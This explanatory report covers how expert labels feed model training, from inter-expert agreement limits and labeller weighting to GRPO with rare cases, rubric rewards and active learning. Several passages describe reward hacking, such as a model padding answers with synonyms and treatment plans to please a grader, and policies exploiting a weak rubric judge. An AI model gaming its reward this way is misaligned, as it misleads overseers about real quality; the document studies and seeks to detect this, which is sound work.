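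Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree, while genuine medical uncertainty made no measurable difference. Organisations can therefore avoid some disagreement by giving experts the full file, although these problems explained only about 3% of the variation. Disputed cases are difficult to predict. The best method ranked a disputed case above an undisputed one 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Physicians can't easily identify the hard cases either. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), they agreed on whether an answer was correct 80–89% of the time, with a kappa of 0.56 to 0.66, but agreed far less on how difficult the questions were.

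Specialists disagree much more on some medical judgements. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which pathologists matched the reference diagnosis for 75% of breast biopsies, but for only 48% of borderline ones. In trials of the main American psychiatric manual, kappa for major depression was 0.28.

Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues (2026), in *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail*, found similar difficulties in law. Experts read a passage from a French court decision alongside an article of the Civil Code and decided whether the court was applying the article without naming it. For example, a court might apply the presumption of good faith by finding that growing rent arrears don't prove bad faith. Two experts judged 1,015 pairs and agreed on 66.6% of them (kappa 0.33). One answered yes to 67% of the pairs and the other to 50%. A third expert settled the 339 disputes and answered no in 93%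 of them.

Floro and colleagues deliberately chose difficult pairs, keeping only those in which, according to OpenAI's o3 model, the court had applied the article. The two experts agreed on 98 of 100 pairs that o3 had rejected. Agreement on everyday cases is therefore weak evidence of agreement on borderline ones.

The best combination of models matched the final verdict on 77% of pairs, and two-thirds of its false positives were pairs the experts had disputed. The experts had disputed 56% of all pairs with a final verdict of no, so about 56% of the false positives would have been disputed pairs even if they had fallen at random. The models made more mistakes where experts disagreed, but they also made many where experts agreed.

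### How disagreement caps measured performance

If test labels are unreliable, even a perfect model can't get a perfect score. Suppose each case has a right answer, yes or no, and two experts each give it with probability a, making their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

Agreement of 80% implies that each expert is right 88.7% of the time. A perfect model scored against one expert's labels would therefore get 88.7%, and all its apparent errors would be the expert's mistakes.

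Experts who trained together may make the same mistakes, which raises their agreement without making them more accurate. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves a limit that doesn't need independence, only that one expert's being right never makes it less likely that another is. For two experts, the limit is:

average accuracy ≤ √((1 + agreement) / 2)

With 80% agreement, the experts' average accuracy can't exceed 94.9%, and neither can a perfect model's average score against their labels. The experts' actual accuracy could be lower. Two experts who shared every misconception would agree completely, so the formula would put the limit at 100% even though both were wrong on some cases.

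Unreliable labels also make good and bad models get similar scores. If 40% of the test labels on a yes/no task are wrong at random, a model that is right 95% of the time scores 59% and one that is right 85% of the time scores 57%. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) makes this argument for cases with no settled answer. If 60% of qualified experts would choose one verdict and 40% the other, anyone trying to match a randomly chosen expert will succeed at most 60% of the time on average. On a test of 100 or more such cases, the chance of scoring above 80% is close to zero, so the test can hardly distinguish an expert from a novice.

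Agreement between individual experts isn't a strict ceiling on a model's score, however. The same paper cites work by Richie and colleagues in which models reached an F1 of 67% and people reached 57% on the same task. This is possible because a model trained on many experts' labels can average out their individual errors. Better test labels also raise the ceiling. If three experts are each right 88.7% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority verdict is right 96.5% of the time, so a perfect model would score 96.5% against it.

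The cap may be much lower on rare types than on the whole test set, since experts who agree on most reports can still disagree about most of those worth escalating. A low score on serious reports could then be due to a bad model, bad labels, or the organisation never having settled what counts as serious, and more training labels would help only if the model is the problem.

### Weighting labellers by skill

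If some labellers are much better than others, a team can give their labels more weight. The method that Ghiasvand and colleagues propose, also called REALM, learns each labeller's skill while it fine-tunes the model. It needs to know who gave each label but doesn't need any answers known to be correct. It treats each label as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a random guess:

P(label) = β × P(model gives that label) + (1 − β) / K

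Here K is the number of possible answers and β is the labeller's estimated skill, from 0 for someone who guesses to 1 for someone whose labels should be treated as fully reliable. Training adjusts β and the model's weights together. Labellers whose answers the model can't predict end up with a low β, so their labels have little influence.

Ghiasvand and colleagues tested the method on three data sets in which crowdworkers had judged whether comments were attacks or toxic, or whether film reviews were favourable. It beat every alternative in all 12 combinations of data set, model size and number of labels per item, by 2.9 points on average. The largest gain, from 84.7% to 92.4%, was on personal attacks with a single label per comment. In tests with simulated errors, the method beat ordinary fine-tuning in 152 of 162 settings, by five points on average.

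These gains would probably be smaller with specialists' labels. The training pools combined the best and worst crowdworkers, some of whom did little better than chance. On a fourth collection, labelled by trained raters who were about equally good, the method made no real difference. The physicians in HealthBench resemble the trained raters more than the crowdworkers, since removing the outliers barely reduced disagreement. The models were also small, with at most 780 million parameters.

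Specialists sometimes differ consistently. For *AIReg-Bench* (2025), six people with legal training judged whether descriptions of AI systems complied with regulation. Their agreement was 0.65 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure like kappa that allows for more than two raters. Two of the six leaned strongly in opposite directions, and without them the figure rose to 0.79. Removing the most extreme raters nearly always raises agreement, though, so the rise doesn't show that those two were wrong.

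REALM could also make rare types harder to learn. It gives less weight to a label that the model rates as unlikely, because the label could be a guess, even when it comes from a good labeller. Suppose a specialist with a β of 0.9 marks an unfamiliar report as serious, and the model had given that answer a probability of 1%. On a yes/no task, the formula implies that the label's effect on the model's weights is only about 15% as strong as in ordinary fine-tuning. Training on similar reports may correct the model, but one or two examples may not be enough. A team that uses such a method should probably exempt expert-confirmed labels from this reduction.

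A single skill score also doesn't show what kinds of mistakes a labeller makes. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compared ways of combining three to seven simulated votes on each item. The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates how often each labeller mistakes each answer for each of the others, recovered the right label 6 to 7 points more often than a majority vote and 4 to 7 points more often than a rule that gave each labeller a single weight. Its lead over the majority vote grew to 9 to 11 points when labellers missed positive cases more often than they raised false alarms, a likely pattern where serious cases are rare. In the tests by Ghiasvand and colleagues, REALM did better than Dawid–Skene, so it isn't clear which method is best. Dawid–Skene also needs several labels per case, which a team with few experts may not have.

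### A second opinion or a new case

With a fixed budget, every second opinion means one fewer new case. If each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, 3,000 labels can cover either 3,000 reports once, with about 300 errors, or 1,000 reports three times each, with about 28 errors after majority voting if the mistakes are independent.

Experiments generally favour labelling new cases over adding more labels to the same ones. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) used three collections of conversations that several people had labelled for emotion, and measured how well a model could predict the panel's votes. The second extra label on an item improved the model's predictions by only about a third as much as the first. For all 15 labelling budgets tested, spreading the labels over more items worked better than concentrating them on fewer. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable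 Ranking Probability* (2024) found a similar pattern in testing, where human ratings produced more stable rankings of systems with one rating on each document than with two ratings on half as many documents.

Rare types are an exception because new examples of them are so hard to find. Suppose the organisation has ten serious reports, each labelled once with a 10% chance of error. Two more opinions on each would take 20 labels and cut the expected number of errors from one to about 0.3. Using those 20 labels on new reports in the order they arrive would add 0.02 serious reports on average. The sensible plan is to have one person label each routine report and several experts label any that might belong to a rare and important type.

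### What 10,000 labels cost

Demand for expert labels has created a large market. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Mercor, which supplies specialists to AI developers, advertised jobs at $10 to $150 an hour, with an average of $86. Mercor has since put the average above $95. Recruiters advertise up to $400 an hour for lawyers, $170 for some physicists and $120 for software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report from October.

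The time per label varies at least as much as the hourly rate. Experts who classified tree measurements for *TreeAgent* (2026) took about five minutes per tree. At that speed, 10,000 labels would take 833 hours and cost about $79,000 at $95 an hour.

| Time per label | Hours for 10,000 labels | Cost at $95 an hour | Cost at $400 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 333 | $32,000 | $133,000 |
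| 5 minutes | 833 | $79,000 | $333,000 |
| 20 minutes | 3,333 | $317,000 | $1,333,000 |

These figures cover one opinion per case and leave out the platform's fee, the time spent writing guidelines and the labels needed for testing. Simple screening may also pay less than the advertised rates, because much of the work on these platforms is harder than giving a verdict.

If a label takes an expert five minutes at $95 an hour, it costs about $8. If the experts label reports in the order they arrive and one in 1,000 is serious, each serious example costs about $7,900. A second expert opinion on that example costs another $8. Having experts recheck only the 1,150 contested reports from the earlier example would cost about $9,100, plus the cost of the first 10,000 labels from non-experts.

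The supply of specialists is growing. Fortune reports that Mercor was paying contractors about $2 million a day in January. By August it was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That is about $133 each per day, or less than an hour and a half of work at the average rate, so most probably work part-time or only on some days. On Prolific, a British platform for data work, experts now make up 30% of participants, according to PYMNTS.

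A large market of experts doesn't help much when the judgement belongs to one organisation. Thousands of lawyers can say whether a contract is valid, but only a firm's own staff know which contracts it would refuse to sign. If five of those staff can each spare four hours a week, 10,000 labels at five minutes each will take them about 42 weeks.

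## Turning expert judgement into a reward function

Reinforcement learning uses far more scores than experts could supply by hand. In the main training run that *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions at every step, for 10,400 steps. That comes to about 5.3 million answers, so a reward function has to score them. How much expert time this saves depends on how well the reward function reproduces the experts' judgement, including on cases they seldom see.

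### The training loop

A widely used algorithm for this kind of training is group relative policy optimisation, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model's answers to the same report differ because the program picks each token at random, in line with the model's probabilities. Once the reward function has scored a group of answers, the algorithm works out each answer's advantage, which measures how far its score is from the group's average:

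Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average of r₁ … r_G) / (standard deviation of r₁ … r_G)

Here rᵢ is the score of answer i, and G is the number of answers in the group. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. The updated model then writes new answers, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose the model writes eight answers to a serious report and only one escalates it. That answer scores 1 and the others 0, so the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The right answer has an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one has −0.38. If four of the eight had been right, the advantages would have been 1 and −1. A right answer therefore has a larger effect when fewer of the eight are right.

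The algorithm compares each answer only with other answers to the same report, so scores don't need to be comparable between reports. A score of 0.6 counts as good if the other answers get 0.3, and as bad if they get 0.9. Using the group average as the expected score also saves memory, because an older method needed a second model, usually of similar size, to estimate it.

### When every answer fails

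If all the answers in a group get the same score, each one equals the average and every advantage is zero. The model learns nothing from that report on that attempt. For answers that are simply right or wrong, Sha, Zhai and Zhao (2026), in *ThinkPrior*, give the chance that a group contains at least one of each:

chance of a mixed group = 1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

In this formula, p is the model's success rate on the case, not the prevalence of the case type.

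| Success rate on the case | 8 answers | 16 answers | 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 57% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 34% | 56% | 96% |
| 1% | 8% | 15% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6% |

With a 1% success rate and eight answers per attempt, about twelve attempts in thirteen produce only wrong answers. A 99% success rate wastes just as many attempts, but by then the model has little left to learn.

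This adds to the difficulty of finding rare cases. Suppose the training set contains one serious report, the model gets it right 1% of the time, and training goes through the set five times. Over those five passes the model will write 40 answers to that report, and the chance that at least one is right is only 33%, unless the model improves by learning from other reports. Supervised fine-tuning on the same report would affect the model on every pass, most strongly when the model gives the expert's answer a low probability. For a type of report that the model nearly always gets wrong, it is probably better to start with supervised fine-tuning on the expert's answers and use reinforcement learning later.

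Several related algorithms have the same weakness, according to *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) proposes comparing scores with a fixed reference instead of the group's average. Every answer in an all-wrong group then has an advantage of −1, and training pushes the model away from all of them. This could work well for a screening verdict, because a model that moves away from "routine" has to move towards "escalate". With open-ended answers, the model may move to another wrong answer. The effect is also weak when the success rate is close to zero.

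Another method, from *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026), gives the model the beginning of a reference solution and lets it finish. The model could solve only about 35% of a set of hard reasoning problems within 16 attempts, and the partial solutions made many of the others learnable. This method would require an expert to write out the reasoning as well as the verdict.

A better prompt may be enough if the model has the necessary ability but isn't using it. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports on a small model that solved only 0.08% of school maths problems with a bare prompt, so more than 99% of groups of eight answers would have been entirely wrong. Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised the success rate to 18.3%, and about 80% of groups then contained both right and wrong answers. The bare prompt had mostly produced text in the right format but with no real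 answer. Examples in the prompt would help much less with a type of report that the model has learned nothing about.

Methods that make training more efficient could worsen the problem with rare types. Sha and colleagues used a smaller model to predict which maths problems would produce mixed groups and trained on those first. This cut wasted groups early in training by 55%, with no clear change in final accuracy. Skipping problems that the model always fails saves computing time, but in a caseload of reports, the ones it always fails might be the serious ones.

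### What OpenAI recommends

In its guide to reinforcement fine-tuning, OpenAI asks for tasks on which experts agree, the model already has some success, and the right answer is hard to guess. On a yes/no task, a model that guesses is right half the time, and training then reinforces whatever reasoning preceded the lucky guess. OpenAI suggests dividing the categories more finely or asking for open-ended answers. When the screening model escalates a report, it could also have to name the danger.

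For rare types, this advice conflicts with the need for some initial success. Suppose the model escalates one type of serious report 20% of the time but names the right danger only 1% of the time. If an answer must also name the danger to count as right, the chance that a group of eight contains both right and wrong answers falls from 83% to 8%. Partial credit helps, for example half the score for the verdict and half for the danger. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* recommends a score that rises gradually as answers improve, rather than a simple pass or fail.

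OpenAI advises starting with several dozen to a few hundred examples to test whether the method helps before investing in a large data set. That is enough for a trial on common cases, but a random sample of that size will probably contain no serious reports. OpenAI also warns that if one label dominates the data, as "routine" does in the screening example, the model may learn to guess that label every time.

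The suggested remedy is to balance the data or give rare cases more weight. Giving a report more weight has no effect if every answer to it fails, because the advantages are then all zero. Balancing the data requires additional serious reports, which the experts still have to find.

### Over-optimisation

OpenAI's *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) works through a medical example with 100 training and 100 test cases. The model had to answer a question about each patient in a single phrase, such as the name of a drug. A reward function that compared the answer's wording with a reference produced no improvement, so the team had another model, GPT-4.1, score the answers using a points scheme. Scores then rose, sometimes by 20 to 30 percentage points, but the answers were no more accurate. The model had learned to pad them with synonyms, doses and whole treatment plans.

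The team rewrote the grading instructions with stricter rules and examples of bad answers. After training with this version, the model's average score on the test cases was 0.72, compared with 0.67 for the original model. With 100 test cases, part of the gain could be chance, and the scores came from the same grader used in training. The team checked the grader with another model but recommends that real projects use experts.

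The padded answers are an example of over-optimisation, in which the score from the reward function keeps rising after the work has stopped improving by the experts' standard. This can happen even when a reward model scores nearly every answer accurately at the start. Suppose the reward model badly overrates 1 in 1,000 of the language model's initial answers. If experts check 500 answers, they have a 61% chance of seeing none of the overrated ones. But whenever one turns up in training, it gets the highest advantage in its group and becomes more probable. Eventually, most answers could be badly overrated. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites research by Gao and colleagues, who found that training against a learned reward model beyond a certain point made outputs worse according to a better reward model.

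A common precaution is to subtract a penalty from the reward when the model gives an answer a much higher probability than it did before training. This keeps the answers similar to those on which the reward model was tested, but it also limits how much the model can improve. For maths and programming, the DeepSeek-R1 team used rules rather than a trained reward model to check answers. For general requests, it used a reward model for helpfulness, trained on 66,000 pairs of answers. But the team applied preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage of training, because it found that the model might exploit them if they were used for longer. Tens of thousands of comparisons evidently don't guarantee that a reward model will stay reliable during long training.

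### Collecting new feedback during training

Training changes the model's outputs, so a reward model trained on early outputs gradually becomes out of date. The team can update the reward model using expert grades of some of the new outputs. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) measured how much expert work this could save.

The study used two tasks with no answer key. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words, and Claude Haiku 4.5 read AI alignment research proposals and planned the best first experiment for each. Stronger models, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, stood in for human experts. For each story or plan, the stand-in expert wrote a detailed critique and then gave a score out of 100.

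To find out how much improvement was possible, Ye and Benton first had the stand-in expert score every output during training. With around 100,000 scored outputs, the average score rose by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. They then replaced the expert with a reward model based on the same small model they were training. At first, this reward model graded outputs using the expert's instructions, and within a few hundred steps the outputs started to get worse by the expert's standard.

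The team trained the model against the reward model for a while, had the expert critique a sample of new outputs, updated the reward model from those critiques, and then repeated the cycle. When the team updated the reward model only through its prompt, they also had the expert score about 100 outputs at regular intervals, and made an update once those scores fell. The results below are shares of the gain that the expert's own scores had produced.

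| Reward model | Stories | Plans |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's instructions only | 8% | 39% |
| Prompt updated from critiques | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert gradings | up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on critiques | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer; 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

For plans, updating the prompt was no better than keeping the expert's original instructions. Updating helped for stories, but nearly all the improvement came from the first update. A strong model could write a grading rubric from only ten critiques. Most of the roughly 3,000 expert gradings went into choosing between rubrics and checking for over-optimisation.

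Fine-tuning the reward model worked much better but required more critiques. For the story task, the smallest version started with 3,000 and added 1,500 in each round. Fine-tuning on a small set made the reward model agree less with the expert on this task, and agreement improved only with a larger set and several passes through it. The few dozen examples that can be enough to teach a verdict may therefore be far too few to teach a model to grade.

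Cutting the gradings from 100,000 to 10,000 is a large saving, but human experts would still cost about $317,000, at 20 minutes per grading and $95 an hour.

### Written feedback and bare scores

Ye and Benton also trained a reward model for stories to predict only the expert's scores, using as much data as the largest fine-tuned version. The stories began to get worse within 200 steps of every update. A reward model that learned from only the critiques did as well as one that learned from both critiques and scores.

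A likely reason is that a score contains very little information. A score of 62 doesn't show whether the expert objected to the plot, the clichés or the ending. If the expert happens to give longer stories higher scores, the reward model may learn to favour length, and training will then produce ever longer stories. In a critique, the expert names the faults, so the reward model can learn to look for them in new stories.

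However, the reward model that learned from scores gave a number straight away, while the others wrote a critique first. Some of their advantage may have come from reasoning about each story before scoring it, rather than from the extra information in the expert's critiques.

Using a model as the expert also leaves open whether the results would hold for human specialists. Claude Opus wrote its critique before choosing a score, so the critique probably contained most of the reasons for the score. A human specialist with tacit judgement might score reliably but explain the scores poorly, and written feedback would then help less. Specialists also disagree with one another, whereas here a single model followed one set of instructions, although its scores varied by four or five points when it graded the same story again. The reward model for plans, Claude Haiku, comes from the same developer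 as its stand-in expert, which may have made the expert's judgement easier to imitate. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and they acknowledge that their setup is a simplification.

### Rubrics as rewards

Experts can also write a rubric and let a judge model decide whether an answer meets each criterion. Each criterion has a weight, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

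reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 if not. Imperfect answers often get different scores because they meet different criteria, and the model can learn from those differences, whereas a right-or-wrong check would give them all zero.

HealthBench uses rubrics of this kind to test models. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians helped create it, and it has 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations. Each conversation has its own rubric, with a median of 11 criteria.

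Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used such rubrics for training in *Rubrics as Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations with several sources of reward, and with supervised fine-tuning for comparison. They tested it on 1,000 other conversations.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge gives an overall score | 23.9% |
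| Judge compares the answer with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers | 35.9% |

Rubrics written by physicians did no better than rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers. If this holds elsewhere, experts could write one good answer per case and leave the rubric to a model, which would save much of their time. In the main experiments, a single list of general criteria for all questions did worse than rubrics written for each question.

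The test favoured training on rubrics, since HealthBench scores answers by rubric. GPT-4o-mini was also the judge in both training and testing, so the trained models may have scored higher because of its mistakes. Later work suggests this is a serious concern.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on medical and scientific questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and checked its decisions against those of three leading models from different developers. They looked at criteria that GPT-4o-mini judged an answer to have newly met since the previous check. Early in the medical training, the three leading models unanimously rejected 39% of these, and by the end they rejected 65%. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

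The two judges made similar kinds of mistakes. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, when it implied the required statement without making it, or when it was on the right topic but missed the required point. Experts can prevent some of these mistakes by writing criteria that each check for one explicit statement.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to detect the problem without outside judges. They put the rubric in the trained model's prompt and compared how probable the resulting answers were with and without it. The difference shrank as training taught the model to meet the criteria unprompted. Under the weak judge, it stopped shrinking at about the point where the three leading models' scores peaked, while GPT-4o-mini's own scores kept rising. A team could treat this levelling off as a sign to stop training and consult its experts.

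### What a rubric leaves out

Even a perfect judge can reward a bad answer if the rubric has the wrong criteria or weights. Gunjal and colleagues show a model-written rubric for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood. A formula yields 780 units, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 in the first four hours, because correcting the acidity too fast can cause harm. The rubric awards 5 points for the formula, 5 for the safe dose, 4 for explaining why the dose is partial, 3 for the calculation, 3 for using the patient's data and 2 for interpreting the results. It deducts 1 point for recommending the full dose without mentioning the risks.

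An answer that applies the formula, cites the patient's data and recommends the full 780 units would get 7 of 22 points (32%). An answer that gives only the safe dose would get 5 points (23%). The dangerous answer scores higher because it meets more of the minor criteria. With the simpler weights that the team used in training, the safe answer would score slightly higher, so the ranking depends on small choices about weights.

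*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that under any weighted sum, an answer can miss a critical criterion and make up the loss on easier ones. One alternative is to group criteria and give credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. ClinConsensus gives no credit to answers that meet too few of its criteria. Such rules are safer for testing, but in training they bring back groups of answers that all score zero.

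Most rubrics also reward what an answer includes much more than they penalise its faults. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed, 90.2% of the weight was for including something and only 8.6% for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Models wrote those rubrics, but the physician-written rubrics in HealthBench were also lopsided, at 76.1% and 22.5%. It is much easier to list the facts an answer should contain than all the ways it could mislead.

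This imbalance showed in the answers. After medical training with the stronger judge, the three leading models preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions when they graded by the rubric, but the original model's on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. The judges were models, not physicians, and the experiment didn't prove that the lopsided rubrics caused the decline. But a rubric that rewards additions and seldom penalises mistakes would be expected to have this effect.

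Researchers have proposed several remedies. HealthBench Professional, a newer set of 525 cases from clinicians' work, adjusts its scores for length, according to *InclusionMed* (2026). *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the model can't tailor its answers to a fixed list. RubricArmor tries to repair faulty rubrics before training begins. None of these methods reliably supplies a criterion for a danger nobody thought of.

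Rubric authors are most likely to overlook something in rare cases, because they have seen few of them. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing the criteria about mistakes to avoid made no difference to the result. They suggest that the model writing the rubrics couldn't anticipate the mistakes that mattered, because that takes expertise. An experienced specialist would do better, but may never have seen some types of rare case.

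An overlooked danger can do more harm than a report that teaches nothing. Suppose a rubric for explanations covers the product, the date and the patient's condition, but not an unusual sign that makes a report serious. The model writes eight answers that all miss the sign. Four mention the date and score 0.62, and the other four score 0.60. Dividing by the standard deviation turns this 0.02 difference into advantages of 1 and −1, the same as if the rubric had covered the sign and only four answers had caught it. The model then learns to mention dates, and its scores don't show that it is missing the danger.

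### Where the reward model has few labels

A trained reward model has to learn about rare types from examples too. If experts critique 3,000 outputs, each about a different randomly chosen report, only about three will concern serious reports. Pretraining is unlikely to have taught the reward model how the organisation judges serious reports. If it wrongly scores "routine" higher for one kind of serious report, it will reward that mistake every time such a report comes up in training.

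The usual checks are unlikely to reveal this. Ye and Benton show that, under simplifying assumptions, a small training step changes the expert's average score by roughly:

change in expert's score ≈ η × average of (expert's score × reward model's advantage)

The constant η depends on the step size. By this estimate, training should help on average if the reward model and the expert tend to prefer the same answers. But if the correlation between the two is 0.6 on routine reports and −0.6 on the one report in 1,000 that is serious, the average correlation is still 0.599. Training could then improve the model on routine reports while making it steadily worse on serious ones. The estimate was also too optimistic in the experiments, often predicting an improvement while the expert's scores were falling.

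Another of Ye and Benton's experiments shows how a reward model can fail where it has no labels. They took the story reward models from successive rounds of feedback and trained a new model from scratch against each. All the reward models agreed with the expert about equally well on early outputs, but after several hundred training steps, those from later rounds agreed with the expert more. The reward models from the second and third rounds produced the full gain, but the one from the first round, which had learned only from the untrained model's outputs, did not. Ye and Benton didn't compare common and rare types of case, so applying this result to rare types is an inference, but the cause would be the same, because the reward model would again have to score outputs unlike those it learned from.

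An organisation can score verdicts without a trained reward model by checking each one against the expert's label. Padding an answer can't raise its score, but every report used in training then needs a label. Explanations still need a rubric or a reward model. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes research in which combining exact checks with rubric scores worked better than using either alone.

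The organisation can also test its reward model separately on serious reports. Ye and Benton needed about 1,000 graded outputs to measure agreement with the expert clearly. With ten serious reports, the organisation could reach that number by having the language model write 100 answers to each and experts grade them all. At five minutes an answer, the grading would take about 83 hours, a tenth of the time needed to find ten serious reports by labelling cases in the order they arrive. The result would apply only to serious reports similar to those ten.

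## Choosing which cases experts label

If experts label reports in the order they arrive, finding ten serious ones takes about 10,000 labels. In a batch where two in five reports were serious, it would take 25. The aim of active learning is to assemble such batches by using the current model to help choose which cases experts label next. The choice depends on what the model has already learned, so the method is least reliable for rare types.

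### Google's advertising study

The boldest claim for active learning comes from Google Ads. Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, describe how the company trains models to recognise ads that break its policies. Their example is clickbait, which makes up less than 1% of ordinary traffic.

First, a general model that has not been fine-tuned on the task is given a description of clickbait and labels a very large number of ads as clickbait or benign. Software then groups similar ads into clusters, separately for each label. Where a clickbait cluster overlaps a benign one, the model is probably confusing the two. Within each overlap, the software picks pairs of closely similar ads with different labels, and experts judge both ads. If there are more pairs than the experts have time for, they start with those that cover more of the range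 of ads.

The team randomly splits the ads that experts have judged into two sets. It fine-tunes the model on one and uses the other to measure how well the model agrees with the experts. The fine-tuned model then labels the ads again, and the cycle repeats until the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other, or until it stops improving.

Krause and Chang tried this on an easier and a harder task with two small Gemini models (1.8 billion and 3.25 billion parameters). For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on about 100,000 labels per task from crowdworkers. The agreement figures in the table are Cohen's kappa.

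| | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-labelled ads used for training | 400–450 | 250 |
| Agreement between experts | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Agreement between crowdworkers and experts | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Smaller model, trained on crowd labels | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Smaller model, trained on expert labels | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Larger model, trained on crowd labels | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Larger model, trained on expert labels | 0.56 | 0.38 |

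The larger model improved a lot with a few hundred expert labels. The smaller one only matched its earlier poor result, though with far less data.

### What the 10,000 refers to

In these experiments, the training sets shrank by a factor of about 220 to 400. The figure of 10,000 refers to larger models that Google uses in production, for which Krause and Chang give no detailed results. Including the test ads, which are not in the training sets, experts judged about 650 ads for the easier task and 400 for the harder one. Two experts rated each ad, which makes about 1,300 and 800 judgements. At $8 per judgement, these would still cost only about $10,000 and $6,000.

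It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from selection, because label quality and the mix of ads changed at the same time. About 5% of the crowd-labelled ads were violations, compared with about 40% of the expert-labelled ones. Krause and Chang didn't test experts' labels on randomly chosen ads or crowdworkers' labels on the selected ads. Random selection would have been a weak comparison, since 450 random ads would contain fewer than five examples of clickbait. But experts could have rechecked a few hundred of the roughly 5,000 ads in the violating class of each crowd-labelled set, much as Bridgewater's experts rechecked only contested labels. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much the clustering added. Krause and Chang found that experts' labels reliably beat crowd labels only when the experts' kappa was above about 0.8, so label quality evidently matters a lot.

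The models also stopped improving well below the experts' level. Even the larger model agreed with the experts slightly less than the crowdworkers did (0.56 versus 0.59 on the easier task, and 0.38 versus 0.41 on the harder one).

The test ads were selected the same way as the training ads, so the scores are hard to apply to ordinary traffic. Suppose a model catches 75% of violations and wrongly flags 19% of benign ads. On a test set with 40% violations, its kappa is 0.56. With the same error rates and 1% violations, kappa would be about 0.05. Most benign ads are probably easier to judge than the selected ones, so the model would do better in practice, but the study doesn't show how much better. The test set may also have put the crowd-trained models at a disadvantage. A model trained on data with 5% violations will tend to flag too few ads when 40% are violations, and a lower threshold for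 flagging might have narrowed the gap.

Finally, the method needs a huge supply of unlabelled cases. Google can apply it to hundreds of billions of ads. An organisation that receives 100,000 reports a year has only about 100 serious ones to find. A training set of 450 reports in which 40% are serious needs 180 of them, which would take nearly two years to collect.

### Harder examples or a wider range

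Google's method favours confusing cases but also spreads them across the range of ads. Other studies have tested difficulty more directly. Shang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *The Harder the Better*, selected 5% of Alpaca, a general collection of 52,000 instructions with model-written answers. They first discarded the 80% that a reward model scored lowest. They then halved what remained by keeping the items that demanded more advanced thinking or drew on more disciplines. Finally, they halved it again by keeping the items that were longer or less like the rest.

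Llama 3.1 8B scored 39.1% on a difficult general exam after training on this subset and 32.8% after training on all of Alpaca. But training on a random 5% of Alpaca produced 37.0%, so about two-thirds of the gain came from using less data. The model had already had instruction training, and training on so much of Alpaca may have made it worse overall.

The same study includes a test on specialist material, traditional Chinese medicine. A language model wrote 10,000 simple training items from gynaecology textbooks and 200 harder ones. Qwen3-8B answered 91 of 165 exam questions correctly before training, 97 after training on the simple items and 102 after training on the hard ones. The five-question difference between the two training sets could easily be chance. No experts labelled the items, so the result has little bearing on how many expert labels a project needs.

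Evidence from November 2026 points the other way. In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) compared random selection with selection by five measures of difficulty, such as how little probability a model gives to the right answer, on three sets of everyday reasoning questions. Random selection was always competitive and often the best. The hard examples tended to come from a narrow part of the data. The researchers grouped all the examples into clusters and measured how far each subset's mix of clusters differed from that of the full set. Accuracy tended to be lower when the difference was larger, with rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90.

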